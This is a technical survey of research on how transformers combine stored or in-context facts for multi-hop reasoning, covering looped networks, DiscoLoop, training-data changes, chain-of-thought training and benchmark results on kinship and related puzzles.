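In the second version, each training example used a new random order, and the prompt listed how all the neighbouring pairs compared. The network answered questions about those pairs perfectly but could not infer how other pairs compared. Its attention heads had learned to find the queried pair in the prompt and copy the label beside it, which was all that training required.

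The second version did better on questions that included A or G, but these do not require transitive inference. Each has only one neighbour in the prompt and always comes out on the same side of the comparison, so a network can recognise it as an end item. Seven items form 42 ordered pairs. Of these, 12 are neighbours and 18 others include an end item, which leaves 12 that test transitive inference.

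When the comparisons are stored in the weights, a network can satisfy all the neighbour comparisons by giving each item one number, its rank. B is then above E because its number is larger. Learning good entity representations does yield unseen facts here, as the 2020 conjecture assumes, because the answer depends only on the two entities' own vectors. Random facts, such as who is whose brother or boss, lack this advantage because no single number per person could encode them.

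The form of the training task could give the in-context network the same advantage. Geerts and colleagues first trained it to continue straight-line relationships between numbers, given examples in the prompt, a task that favours ordering items along a line. The network then inferred the order of distant items from the neighbour comparisons in the prompt without further training. It also learned to do this when the training questions included distant pairs, which it could not answer by copying a label.

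## Changes that let models combine stored facts

Wang and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, traced the failure on two-hop questions to the upper layers, which never store a fact that appears in training only on its own. If they are right, changing the model's design or training data so that its upper layers can access such facts should let it start answering these questions. Several groups tried such changes in 2025 and 2026, which also tested the explanation.

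### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends its input through the same stack of layers several times. If f stands for the stack and h⁽ʳ⁾ for the vectors after pass r, then

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

and the network reads its answer from the vectors after the last pass. All passes share the same weights, so a fact stored once is available in each of them. Given "Natasha, brother, boss", the first pass can find Gregorio, and the second can look up Gregorio's boss in the same layers that learned this fact on its own.

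Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with a four-layer network and one, two, four or eight passes. They used the same kind of world as Wang and colleagues, again with 5% of the 40,000 facts isolated. The hardest test required combining two isolated facts. With one pass, the network is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed completely. With two passes, it learned to answer these questions, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs. With four passes, accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 epochs. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves.

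More passes also mean more computation, so depth alone might explain the gain. To check this, Kohli and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice. It never learned to answer questions about two isolated facts, however long it trained. When the first fact was isolated, the bridge entity appeared in the model's internal states only from the seventh layer on, which left almost no layers for a second lookup.

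The looped network learned in three stages. It memorised the training questions, then solved new questions about combined facts, and only then solved questions about isolated facts. The last stage requires long training. At 512 examples per step, 7,000 epochs are about 4.3 million steps, more than twice as many as Wang and colleagues used to train their ordinary transformers. A looped model that seems to fail may not have trained for long enough.

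Zhang and colleagues made the same change to their eight-layer network by giving the top four layers the weights of the bottom four. They trained this looped network for 1.2 million steps, or 87 hours, about a third as long as the ordinary one.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% | 97% |
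| Combined | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the looped network, 80% in the second row and 60% in the last, possibly because the table's results come from a larger network. A looped network with only two layers, run twice, reached about 10% in the last row, and deeper ones did better. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

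Sharing weights also made the vectors for the same entity more similar. Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for the bridge entity after the fifth layer with the vector that the first layer produces when the entity's own name is in the input. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. Because the same weights process both vectors, training pushes the vectors towards a common form.

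### Longer chains and a false success

A looped network can also run more passes at test time than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues used this to test chains of facts longer than any in the training data. They trained on 200 entities and ten relations, starting with single facts and two-hop questions and adding the next length whenever accuracy reached 95%. A network trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts. It failed on longer chains with eight passes, but solved chains of up to 24 facts with extra passes.

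To separate the effect of the number of passes from that of the training chains, several networks were trained on chains of up to 12 facts. The network with six passes handled chains of up to 14 facts, and the one with eight handled up to 19. Too many extra passes made the answers worse again. The correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew at first, then shrank with every further pass.

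In an earlier version of the experiment, networks did far better, and those trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80. They had learned which entities tend to come at the end of a given sequence of relations, and they answered without using the start of the chain. When the researchers replaced individual internal vectors with ones from another question, only the vectors for the last few relations made much difference to the answer.

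Random facts make this shortcut possible because each relation maps some entities to the same target. If each relation maps each of 200 entities to a random one, only about 127 can be the answer after one step, and about ten after forty steps. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation a permutation, so that no two entities share a target and all 200 remain possible answers.

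### A bridge entity in the wrong format

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers a harder test. They built two separate worlds with the same 50 relations. Each world had 500 entities, 5,000 facts and 50,000 two-hop chains. Training included all the facts from both worlds but only 10,000 two-hop questions, all from the first. The second world's facts therefore appeared in training only individually, and none of its entities had been the bridge between two facts in a training question.

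A network with two passes answered all the training questions correctly, 71.1% of new questions about the first world and 8.3% of questions about the second. It got nearly all the questions about the second world wrong even though the second pass had access to all the knowledge it needed. After the first pass, the network could already state each individual fact, and at the position of the first relation it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds.

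The second pass had trouble because of the form in which it received the entity. The network had learned facts about Gregorio from the embedding of "Gregorio", but the vector after the first pass had a cosine similarity of 0.33 with the bridge entity's embedding in the first world and 0.27 in the second. This is enough to identify the entity, because unrelated embeddings are nearly perpendicular to the vector and score much lower. But at 0.27, about 93% of the vector's squared length lies in other directions, which are also part of the second pass's input.

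Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing that one vector in the trained network. They took the token b with the highest probability and mixed its embedding W_b, suitably scaled, into the vector h:

h ← (1 − α) h + α · norm(W_b)

The number α sets the strength of the mixture. At α = 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% in both worlds. The weights did not change, so the network must already have been able to complete the second step.

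The looped networks of Kohli and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mostly solved the problem without this correction, for reasons that are less clear. Fu and colleagues point out that the isolated facts in Kohli's test involved the same entities as the combined ones. Each entity there has about 19 combined facts for every isolated one, so training has used nearly every entity as a bridge. In Zhang's looped network, the similarity between the bridge vector and the embedding was 0.68, about twice as high as in Fu's. Ye and colleagues found that vectors from isolated facts no longer line up with the others when half of all facts are isolated, as they are in Fu's data.

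Fu's network also had less training. It had two training questions per combined fact, compared with 7.2 in the other two studies, and about 60 million training examples in total, compared with about 2.2 billion for Kohli's two-pass network. Longer training might have aligned the vectors without intervention, but the intervention shows where the error was when training stopped.

This result also narrows the conjecture of Gontier and colleagues. Fu's network represents each entity well enough to name it every time, but not in the form that the next step of the computation requires.

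### Passing on the word along with the vector

DiscoLoop builds the correction into the network. After each pass except the last, the network converts its vector h at every position into probabilities p_v for all the tokens v in the vocabulary. It then averages the tokens' embeddings W_v with those probabilities as weights and adds the result to h:

h̃ = h + α · norm(Σ_v p_v W_v)

The next pass receives h̃. If the network predicts "Gregorio" with high confidence, the sum is nearly the embedding of "Gregorio". If its confidence is low, the sum is a blend of several embeddings. α is either fixed at 1 or a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each position. Unlike the intervention, this operation doesn't pick a single token, so ordinary training can adjust everything that feeds into it.

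DiscoLoop eventually scored nearly 100% on both worlds, passing 80% around epoch 500 of 3,000. The plain looped network stayed at about 70% on the first world and below 10% on the second. An ordinary network of the same depth, with twice as many weights, scored below 20% on the first world and almost zero on the second.

Early in training, the looped networks could answer the two-hop training questions after a single pass, which means they had memorised the answers. They lost this ability just as their accuracy on new questions rose. The change came earlier and was sharper in DiscoLoop, presumably because a usable bridge entity makes the second pass useful sooner.

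DiscoLoop's advantage grew with longer chains. On questions that join three facts from the second world, it reached about 65% accuracy, while the other two networks stayed near zero. With facts written as English sentences, DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second world, even in questions such as "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?", which name the relations in reverse order.

The gain on ordinary text was much smaller. Fu and colleagues trained three language models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain loop and 49.8% for PonderLM, a design that passes on only the embeddings. Those benchmarks don't isolate the ability to combine stored facts, so the difference is weak evidence about performance on two-hop questions. It is also unclear what the method would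 pass on for a person whose name takes several tokens, since no single embedding represents that person.

### Changing only the training data

If the upper layers of an ordinary transformer lack a fact because storing it there never reduces the training loss, different training data might be enough to let the model combine its stored facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the eight-layer GPT-2 design of the earlier studies and changed only the data.

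In a single fact such as "Gregorio, boss, Wayne", the relation comes second. In the question "Natasha, brother, boss", the same relation comes third, after the position where the network forms the bridge entity. The researchers therefore also trained the model on a second version of each fact, with a meaningless placeholder token in front. "Placeholder, Gregorio, boss, Wayne" puts Gregorio and "boss" in the positions they would have in the second half of a two-hop question. The training data still contained no two-hop question about an isolated fact.

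The main experiment used a small, dense world of 200 entities and 20 relations, in which every entity has every relation. With the added versions, the network eventually answered all the questions about two isolated facts. Without them it stayed near zero. The researchers then removed parts of the new data to find out which mattered:

- When only the isolated facts had a placeholder version, the network failed on questions about them.
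- When all the combined facts but only some of the isolated ones had it, the network succeeded on part of these questions.
- When all the facts had it but the researchers removed the two-hop questions from training, the network failed on combined facts too.

The first of these results is the most informative because it suggests that the position of a fact alone does not explain the outcome. Otherwise, placeholder versions of the isolated facts should have been enough. A network can answer "placeholder, Gregorio, boss" with its lower layers, as it does for any single fact, without storing anything in its upper layers. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the combined facts connect the two formats. The network's upper layers already use these facts in two-hop questions, so seeing them behind a placeholder may lead the network to process both formats the same way, including for the isolated facts.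 This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the evidence consists of accuracy scores, not measurements inside the network.

The result shows that ordinary transformers can do this kind of reasoning. It is still consistent with the layer-based explanation, because the new data seem to lead the upper layers to store isolated facts. A looped network gets the same benefit without extra examples, but it requires a different design.

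The experiment is small, however. Its world has 4,000 facts, and the roughly 200 isolated ones form only about 200 test questions. On the usual world of 2,000 entities, accuracy had not reached 100% when training ended, and using placeholder versions for only some of the isolated facts did not help. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to bring accuracy to 100%, but they lacked the computing resources to try it.

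### Writing the bridge entity down

A model can also write the bridge entity before it answers, which is a form of chain of thought (CoT). In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary transformers to do this on the same kind of world with 5% isolated facts. Given "Natasha, brother, boss", the model had to produce "Gregorio" and then "Wayne".

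Written steps made training far easier. With them, an eight-layer network was nearly perfect on new questions about combined facts after about 4,000 training steps, and it later learned questions about isolated facts. Even a two-layer network reached 99.4% on questions about two isolated facts after 20,000 training steps, while the eight-layer network without written steps still scored zero on them after millions.

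Writing the name solves both the missing second copy and the misaligned vector, because the name returns to the network as an ordinary embedding. The match with training is not exact, since "boss" now comes before "Gregorio" and in the single fact it comes after, but the network handled this change of order.

Yao and colleagues also took a network trained in this way and ran it twice in a row with the same weights, without letting it write anything. It could still produce the correct final answer. Learning to write the step seems to have prepared the network to reuse its weights, as looped networks do by design.

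Errors in the written steps greatly reduce accuracy. When 5% of the training questions had a wrong bridge entity, the two-layer network's accuracy on isolated facts fell from 99.4% to 51.3%. When 5% instead had a correct bridge entity but a wrong final answer, accuracy was still 97.8%.

The paper offers a theory of the benefit. In simplified notation, it bounds the gap between the error on test questions and the error on training questions:

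gap² ≤ (c · s / N) · (D_step + D_answer)

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of test questions with unfamiliar patterns, and c is a constant. D_step measures how much the step after a question differs between the training data and the unfamiliar questions, and D_answer measures the same for the answer after the step. Training on written steps makes both differences small, since each step alone is familiar. The division by N looks doubtful, because more training data of the same kind would not remove a mismatch with the test. The theory is useful mainly for splitting the problem into two familiar tasks.

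### When the pattern of steps is missing

Training on written steps did not by itself let models answer longer questions. Yao and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on two-hop questions with written steps, then asked it three-hop questions. It failed, although it had learned every fact and how to write down a bridge entity. When they split each question into two overlapping two-hop questions, the model could answer both. When they added three-hop questions to the training data, 3.6 for every single fact, accuracy rose above 90% for both combined and isolated facts. The small kinship models that had learned to write proofs of one, three and five steps were similarly weak at the lengths in between.

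Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, examined this weakness with chains of letters. Each letter has a number, and a fixed rule, such as "B is A plus 1", determines the next letter's number. The model has to learn these rules from training texts that show only short fragments of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters. In the test, it must produce the whole chain, with every letter and number in the right order. Each text has several lines that repeat the same letters with different numbers, so the model can also learn to copy the order of the letters from an earlier line.

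Without an example in the prompt, the models nearly always failed. They computed the correct number whenever the researchers supplied the earlier part of the chain, but they could not predict the next letter, probably because the unrelated letters made it hard to predict in training. With one complete example in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply. The example showed the order of the letters, and the models computed the new numbers themselves, even though no training text had contained the full chain.

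Yin and Wang found the mechanism by plotting the attention weights. An early head records which letters have just appeared, and a later head finds the matching place in the earlier line and copies the letter that follows it. This pair is called an induction head. Networks with at least two layers and two heads per layer solved chains of five letters almost perfectly after training on fragments of up to three letters. A network with one layer and one head got 2% right.

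Accuracy also depended on the length of the fragments. It stayed low when they covered less than about 30% of the full chain and rose quickly above that, so a chain of ten letters needed fragments of about three letters. Much larger networks, with 12 and 36 layers, had the same threshold.

### Storage, format and coverage

The remedies suggest three possible causes of the failure: facts stored in the wrong layers, a bridge entity in the wrong format, and training data that never show the required pattern. Looping mainly addresses the first, DiscoLoop the second and the new training data the third. In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept separate weights for the lower and upper layers and tried to obtain the benefits of looping by other means. The results show how closely the first two causes are connected.

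The first experiment added a training stage that fed the embeddings of each individual fact directly into the fifth layer, so that the upper half learned all the facts. The second experiment trained the two halves separately on the facts and used the full network only for two-hop questions.

| Training | Isolated, then combined | Combined, then isolated | Isolated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
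| Upper half also learns all facts | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Each half learns all facts separately | 25% | high | 15% |

The first experiment fixed the storage problem. The network could then easily answer questions that begin with a combined fact and end with an isolated one. But it failed on questions that begin with an isolated fact, which the ordinary network had mostly answered. The upper half had learned to use vectors that resemble embeddings, and the lower half probably did not produce such vectors from isolated facts. Giving the upper layers the facts is therefore not enough unless both halves represent entities in the same way.

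Every remedy depends on what the training data covers, though to different degrees. An ordinary transformer needs training examples that use each fact in the second position, or a substitute such as the placeholder versions. Looped networks and networks that write the bridge entity can do without these examples, but their training still included thousands of two-hop questions about other facts. The failure on three-hop questions shows that even networks that write out the steps still need examples of the pattern itself.

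Nobody seems to have measured how much of the long training that looped networks need is due to vector format. One could apply Fu and colleagues' intervention to Kohli's two-pass network at regular points during its 7,000 epochs. If the intervention sharply raised accuracy on isolated facts early in training, the network would already have had the facts and the method, and would have spent most of its training aligning the vectors.

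## Large pretrained models on the same kinds of question

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained only on puzzles or invented facts. Large language models have billions of weights and are trained on trillions of tokens of text before they are tested on kinship puzzles. If small networks or too little varied text caused the failure on new combinations, these models should no longer fail this way.

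Nobody can list every fact in a large pretrained model's training text, so it is hard to measure how many of the test facts the model has already seen. The web probably mentions a Florence who is Gregorio's sister, for example. Such a match matters little for CLUTRR, whose families are fictional. The scores below show how well a model combines facts given in the prompt, but not whether unseen facts are harder for it than familiar ones.

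As in the earlier experiments, scores depend on whether a model writes out its steps or answers in a single pass. Companies now train some models, called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. The same model can score very differently in the two modes, so a score means little unless the reader knows which mode was used.

### Scores on the standard test

The standard CLUTRR test file has 1,048 crowd-written stories from level 2 to level 10. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) ran a range of models on it in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and a later version of the paper adds OpenAI's GPT-5. With the plain prompt, a model received the story, a question such as "How should Florence address Betty?" and a list of possible relations. The step-by-step prompt added four worked examples. In a third set-up, the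 model only extracted the facts. A program then found every chain of facts between the two people, and a logic solver derived an answer from each chain using expert-written rules.

| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 33.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.2% | 35.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2% | 52.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.9% | 53.0% | 66.1% |
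| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 57.6% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9% | 57.4% | 67.6% |
| o1-mini | 58.4% | 61.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 28.6% | 55.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 73.2% | 70.2% | 72.3% |

The Qwen row comes from Mohsenvand, who asked that model once for a single word and once for up to 768 tokens of working. In the other rows, models given the plain question may not have answered in one pass, because the prompt didn't forbid working. GPT-4o wrote 197 tokens on average when given the same kind of prompt on a benchmark of spatial puzzles.

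GPT-5 gives the clearest comparison because users can set how much it reasons before answering. It got 28.6% right at minimal effort, less than the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and 73.2% at medium effort. At minimal effort, adding only the worked examples raised its score to 55.2%, presumably because they prompted it to write out steps in the answer itself.

In the last column, six of the eight scores lie between 65% and 68%, although the models differ greatly in size and age. The solver applies the same rules every time, so the errors on the remaining third or so of the questions must come from the facts that the models extract, the rules themselves or the answer key. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues list wrong genders, missing relations and wrong people among the common extraction errors. In 39 stories, the facts GPT-4o extracted did not connect the two people. The experts' rules do not improve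 GPT-5's results at medium effort.

The scoring favours the hand-written rules a little. An answer counts as correct if any relation a system returns is right, and the solver can return one for each chain. When the researchers kept only the shortest chain, GPT-4o's score dropped to about 65%, based on their breakdown of the stories. They also found wrong and ambiguous entries in the answer key, so the score a perfect reader would get is unknown.

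Clean puzzles give a better idea of what the models can do. *Less but Sufficient* picks out 330 two-fact questions whose answers hold even in families with half-siblings. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered all of them. When the context lacked facts that the answer depends on, three larger models declined to answer, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B still answered 68% and 64% of the questions.

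### Accuracy by chain length

The comparison above combines the scores for all levels. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) breaks them down by chain length for five newer models. It uses its own sample of 3,073 CLUTRR stories, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with those on the standard file. Every model wrote out its reasoning before choosing one of 21 relations. In the last two rows, the model only extracted the facts, and a program combined them.

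| Model | Levels 2–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 6–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% | 29.7% | 28.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57.0% | 43.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.9% | 54.1% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 74.2% | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a program | 88.9% | 75.9% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a program | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.8% | 69.5% |

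GPT-5.4 loses 29 points between the shortest and the longest chains. Most of this loss probably has a cause other than failure to reason over long chains, because GPT-5.4 still loses 23 points when a program combines the relations without mistakes. A small error rate in reading each fact is enough to produce such a decline. If a system misreads 4% of the facts, independently of one another, and any misreading spoils the answer, the expected scores for the four columns are 90%, 83%, 77% and 69%. GPT-5.4 with a program scored within five points of each of these.

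Longer stories are also more likely to contain a paraphrase that contradicts the answer key. The small models also have trouble combining relations. Gemma 4 E4B gained 28 points on the longest chains when a program combined the relations instead.

### Learning the rules before applying them

In 2023, when models were much weaker at this, researchers suspected that the models recalled the wrong composition rules. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, the paper with GPT-4's list of 98 kinship rules, introduced a prompting method called Hypotheses-to-Theories (HtT), which separates learning rules from using them. Zhu (2024) devotes a chapter of the thesis *Learning Representations for Reasoning* to this method.

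In the induction stage, the model solves training puzzles with known answers and writes down each rule it uses. The method keeps a rule if it occurs often enough and the answers that rely on it are correct often enough. A false rule can lead to a correct answer once by luck, but it seldom does so repeatedly.

HtT's deduction stage puts the surviving rules into the prompt as a library. For each test puzzle, the model has to find the composition rule it needs in the library instead of recalling it from its weights. Tags group the rules to make the right one easier to find. Neither stage changes the model's weights, so the rules remain readable and a person can correct them.

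Chen and Ma's main method is similar to HtT but stricter. A program learns a table of rules from the models' worked solutions to level-2 puzzles. At test time, it checks every inferred step against the table. If a step breaks a rule, the program corrects the relation, and the model rewrites everything after that step. On levels 8 to 10, the method raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.9% to 75.1% and Qwen 3.5 4B's from 19.1% to 61.9%.

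These gains show how much correct rules help, but they are weaker evidence about whether a system can learn those rules, because Chen and Ma compared the learned table with the benchmark's own and added the missing entries. On long chains, the repaired reasoning also beat the program that combined the extracted facts by itself. A model that works through a story seems to read it more accurately than one that has to list all the facts first.

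The program also sorted the errors by type. Wrong rules, the kind of error HtT was meant to fix, made up 43% to 49% of the errors in the three small models, but 16% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least three quarters of these two models' errors concerned the direction of a relation. For example, the story says that Wayne is Howard's son, but the chain needs Howard's relation to Wayne, so the solver must turn "son" into "father" before combining it with the next fact. Because the program has to parse the direction of each sentence, some of these errors may be its own. Still, large models seem to know the composition rules.

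### Long chains in plain statements

Tests with plain statements separate the effect of chain length from the difficulty of reading a story. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests sixteen open models on logic chains that differ only in length, from 1 to 128 links. Most models scored at or near 100% up to 64 links. At 128, the five small instruction-tuned models and two larger ones still made no errors, while DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 85% and an 8-billion-weight reasoning model to 70%. The interval for the 70% score is 48% to 86%, consistent with only about 20 trials, so the ranking at 128 links is uncertain. The high scores at 64 links are stronger evidence because they recur in most of the models.

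Models do worse when they also have to find the chain. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a random set of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. Models without long written reasoning failed. Reasoning models did much better but did not solve the task completely.

The two groups also found different problems hard. Suppose there are n variables and each pair has the same probability of appearing in an equality. Models without long reasoning did worst when this probability was near

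ln n / (n − 1)

which is about 8% for 50 variables. Around this point, a random set of equalities goes from several separate groups to one connected group, so the answer is hardest to guess from the look of the prompt. Reasoning models did worst where the shortest chains between variables were at their longest. That is what one would expect of a solver that follows the chain and sometimes loses its place.

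Kinship questions can also require many answers that agree with one another. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gives models ten facts about a family of eleven people and asks for all the other relations. No answer needs a chain of more than five facts, but every model tested contradicted itself at a noticeable rate.

The strongest models of late 2026 do far better when they can write at length. In November, Mohsenvand had GPT-6 Astra carry out eight textbook algorithms without tools, including searching a network and sorting a list. It solved all 64 problems with 16 items exactly, and 63 of the 64 problems with 64 items. Its answers to the 64-item network problems ranged from about 3,800 to 23,600 tokens. This small test covered one model and did not involve kinship stories, but each algorithm requires many dependent steps in the right order.

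### Answers in a single pass

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, prevented models from writing out intermediate steps. They generated CLUTRR stories from fixed sentences, ended each with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and took the model's next token as its answer. Guessing among the fourteen possible relations would be right 7% of the time, or 14% if the guesser got the gender from the name. The models ranged from GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4.

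Smaller models did poorly at every length. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the answers to short puzzles several layers before the answers to long ones. The models also used more layers to move information between words when the chains were longer. This fits the two-hop experiments, in which chaining more facts takes more layers.

A model's output can understate this ability. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% on level-10 stories when Curth and colleagues read the answer from its middle layers, but only 10% at the output, where its most probable token was often a blank line to fill in. It had been trained on conversations in a fixed format that this test did not use. A model can therefore find the relation but score low in one pass because it does not finish the sentence as the experimenter expected.

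### Familiar words and invented words

If a model had learned the rules themselves, changing the words of a puzzle would not affect its answers. Pashby (2026) tested this in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* with 500 pairs of kinship puzzles. One version of each pair uses ordinary English, such as "Ben is a parent of Eric." The other defines invented words, such as "nuk (x, y)" for "x is a parent of y," and uses them to state the same facts. The people, the question and the correct answer stay the same. The puzzles cover relations such as aunt, cousin and son-in-law, most of which follow from two or three facts.

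| Model | Ordinary words, answer only | Invented words, answer only | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

In the answer-only columns, the models gave one line with no visible working. Three of the four were nearly perfect with ordinary words, so current models can apply composition rules to in-context facts in one pass when the chains are short. They scored 5 to 27 points lower with invented words, but this gap almost disappeared when they could use up to 512 tokens for reasoning.

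In one of the puzzles, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models correctly answered "son-in-law" to the English version. With the invented words, three of them answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

The invented words add a lookup for every fact. The model must find the definition of "nuk" and translate the fact into one about parenthood before combining it with the next. Written reasoning lets it translate first and combine later, while a single pass has to fit both steps into the same layers. This is a likely explanation, but Pashby did not look inside the models, and the two versions differ in length and in the order of the facts. Part of the gap also comes from producing the answer. In a follow-up with extra facts and the reasoning channel off, Gemma 4 31B scored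 36 points lower with invented words, but only 4 points lower when the prompt listed the fifteen permitted answers.

Qwen3.8 27B's low scores partly reflect invalid answers. Only 394 of its 500 answers to the ordinary puzzles, and 253 of its answers to the invented ones, were relations that the scoring accepts. Among these valid answers, it was right 82% of the time on the ordinary puzzles and 57% on the invented ones, so the gap remains but is smaller.

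The two versions of each puzzle differ in their relation words but use the same names, so they don't test what happens when only the names change, which is closer to the conjecture of Gontier and colleagues. The same 500 family graphs could be used to test this by keeping the English relations and replacing common first names with rare ones or random strings. If accuracy fell in the answer-only setting, the cause would have to be how the model represents or tracks people. If the drop disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning, that would suggest it has trouble tracking people in a single pass, not a lasting inability to tell them apart.

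### Two facts and a birth year

Instruction-tuned models such as Gemma 4 undergo a lot of further training after pretraining on web text. Allen-Zhu's *Canon Layers at Scale*, the latest part of *Physics of Language Models*, measures what pretraining alone provides. It compares 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. At least half of the designs differ from ordinary transformers in how they pass information between tokens, and many include Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

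In one very simple two-fact test, the prompt gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three statements that link other people to them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing any steps. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

No model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-weight transformers came closest, at about 50%, the score expected from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. The 8-billion-weight transformer with Canon layers still matched Llama 3.1 8B on common benchmarks after training on a fifteenth as many tokens.

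These facts are in the prompt, so a missing second copy in the upper layers cannot explain the failure. The model would have to find Ann in Bob's statement and then find Ann's year before it produces its next token. It apparently gets little practice at this from general web text.

Size is therefore a poor substitute for practice at combining facts. T5-small has less than a hundredth of the weights, but it solved every level-2 kinship puzzle after training on such puzzles. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of in-context reasoning early in pretraining, because later training tends to improve skills that a model already has. T5-small learned to chain facts after pretraining, which is evidence against a strict version of this claim. However, it did so on one narrow kind of puzzle, and the experiment did not test whether the skill carried over to birth years.

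### New combinations without longer chains

Nearly all the tests above make puzzles harder by making them longer. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that increasing length alone does not measure systematic generalisation. A model can fail on new combinations that are no longer than its training examples, and a test of length would miss that failure.

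The TranSGrid task uses a six-by-six board of digits. The model is given a starting board and a target board and has to list moves that turn the first into the second. Each of the 86 distinct moves shifts a row or column, swaps neighbouring rows or columns, or rotates a block of four cells. Any list that reaches the target counts as correct. A later move can undo or cover up part of an earlier one, leaving few visible traces of the moves in between.

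Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million boards that needed one to nine moves. The largest had 88 million weights, so the results are more relevant to the test design than to today's language models. That model solved 79.6% of the boards in an ordinary held-out test, which were drawn in the same way as the training set. It solved 55.3% in the TranSGrid test, which deliberately included combinations of moves whose effects partly cancel.

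| TranSGrid subset | Moves in the reference solution | Solved by the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 4 | 95.9% |
| Medium | 5 to 8 | 54.3% |
| Hard | 9 to 12 | 15.8% |

The medium boards are the best evidence for the researchers' point. The model missed almost half of them, even though all were within the training lengths. The researchers then tested two simpler variants, one in which the moves hardly interacted and one in which the prompt supplied every move except the last. Either change brought the scores back to about the level of the ordinary test.

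A clean kinship chain is closer to these easy variants because the story supplies the facts, a single route connects the two people, and each composition rule gives the same result whatever else is in the family. The named-people test of Gontier and colleagues was in one respect harder than a test of length, since the models failed even at level 2, a length they had trained on. Some of the drop on TranSGrid may come from the training data. Randomly drawn boards probably contain few of the cancelling combinations chosen for the test, so training on more of them might close part of the gap without any change to the model.
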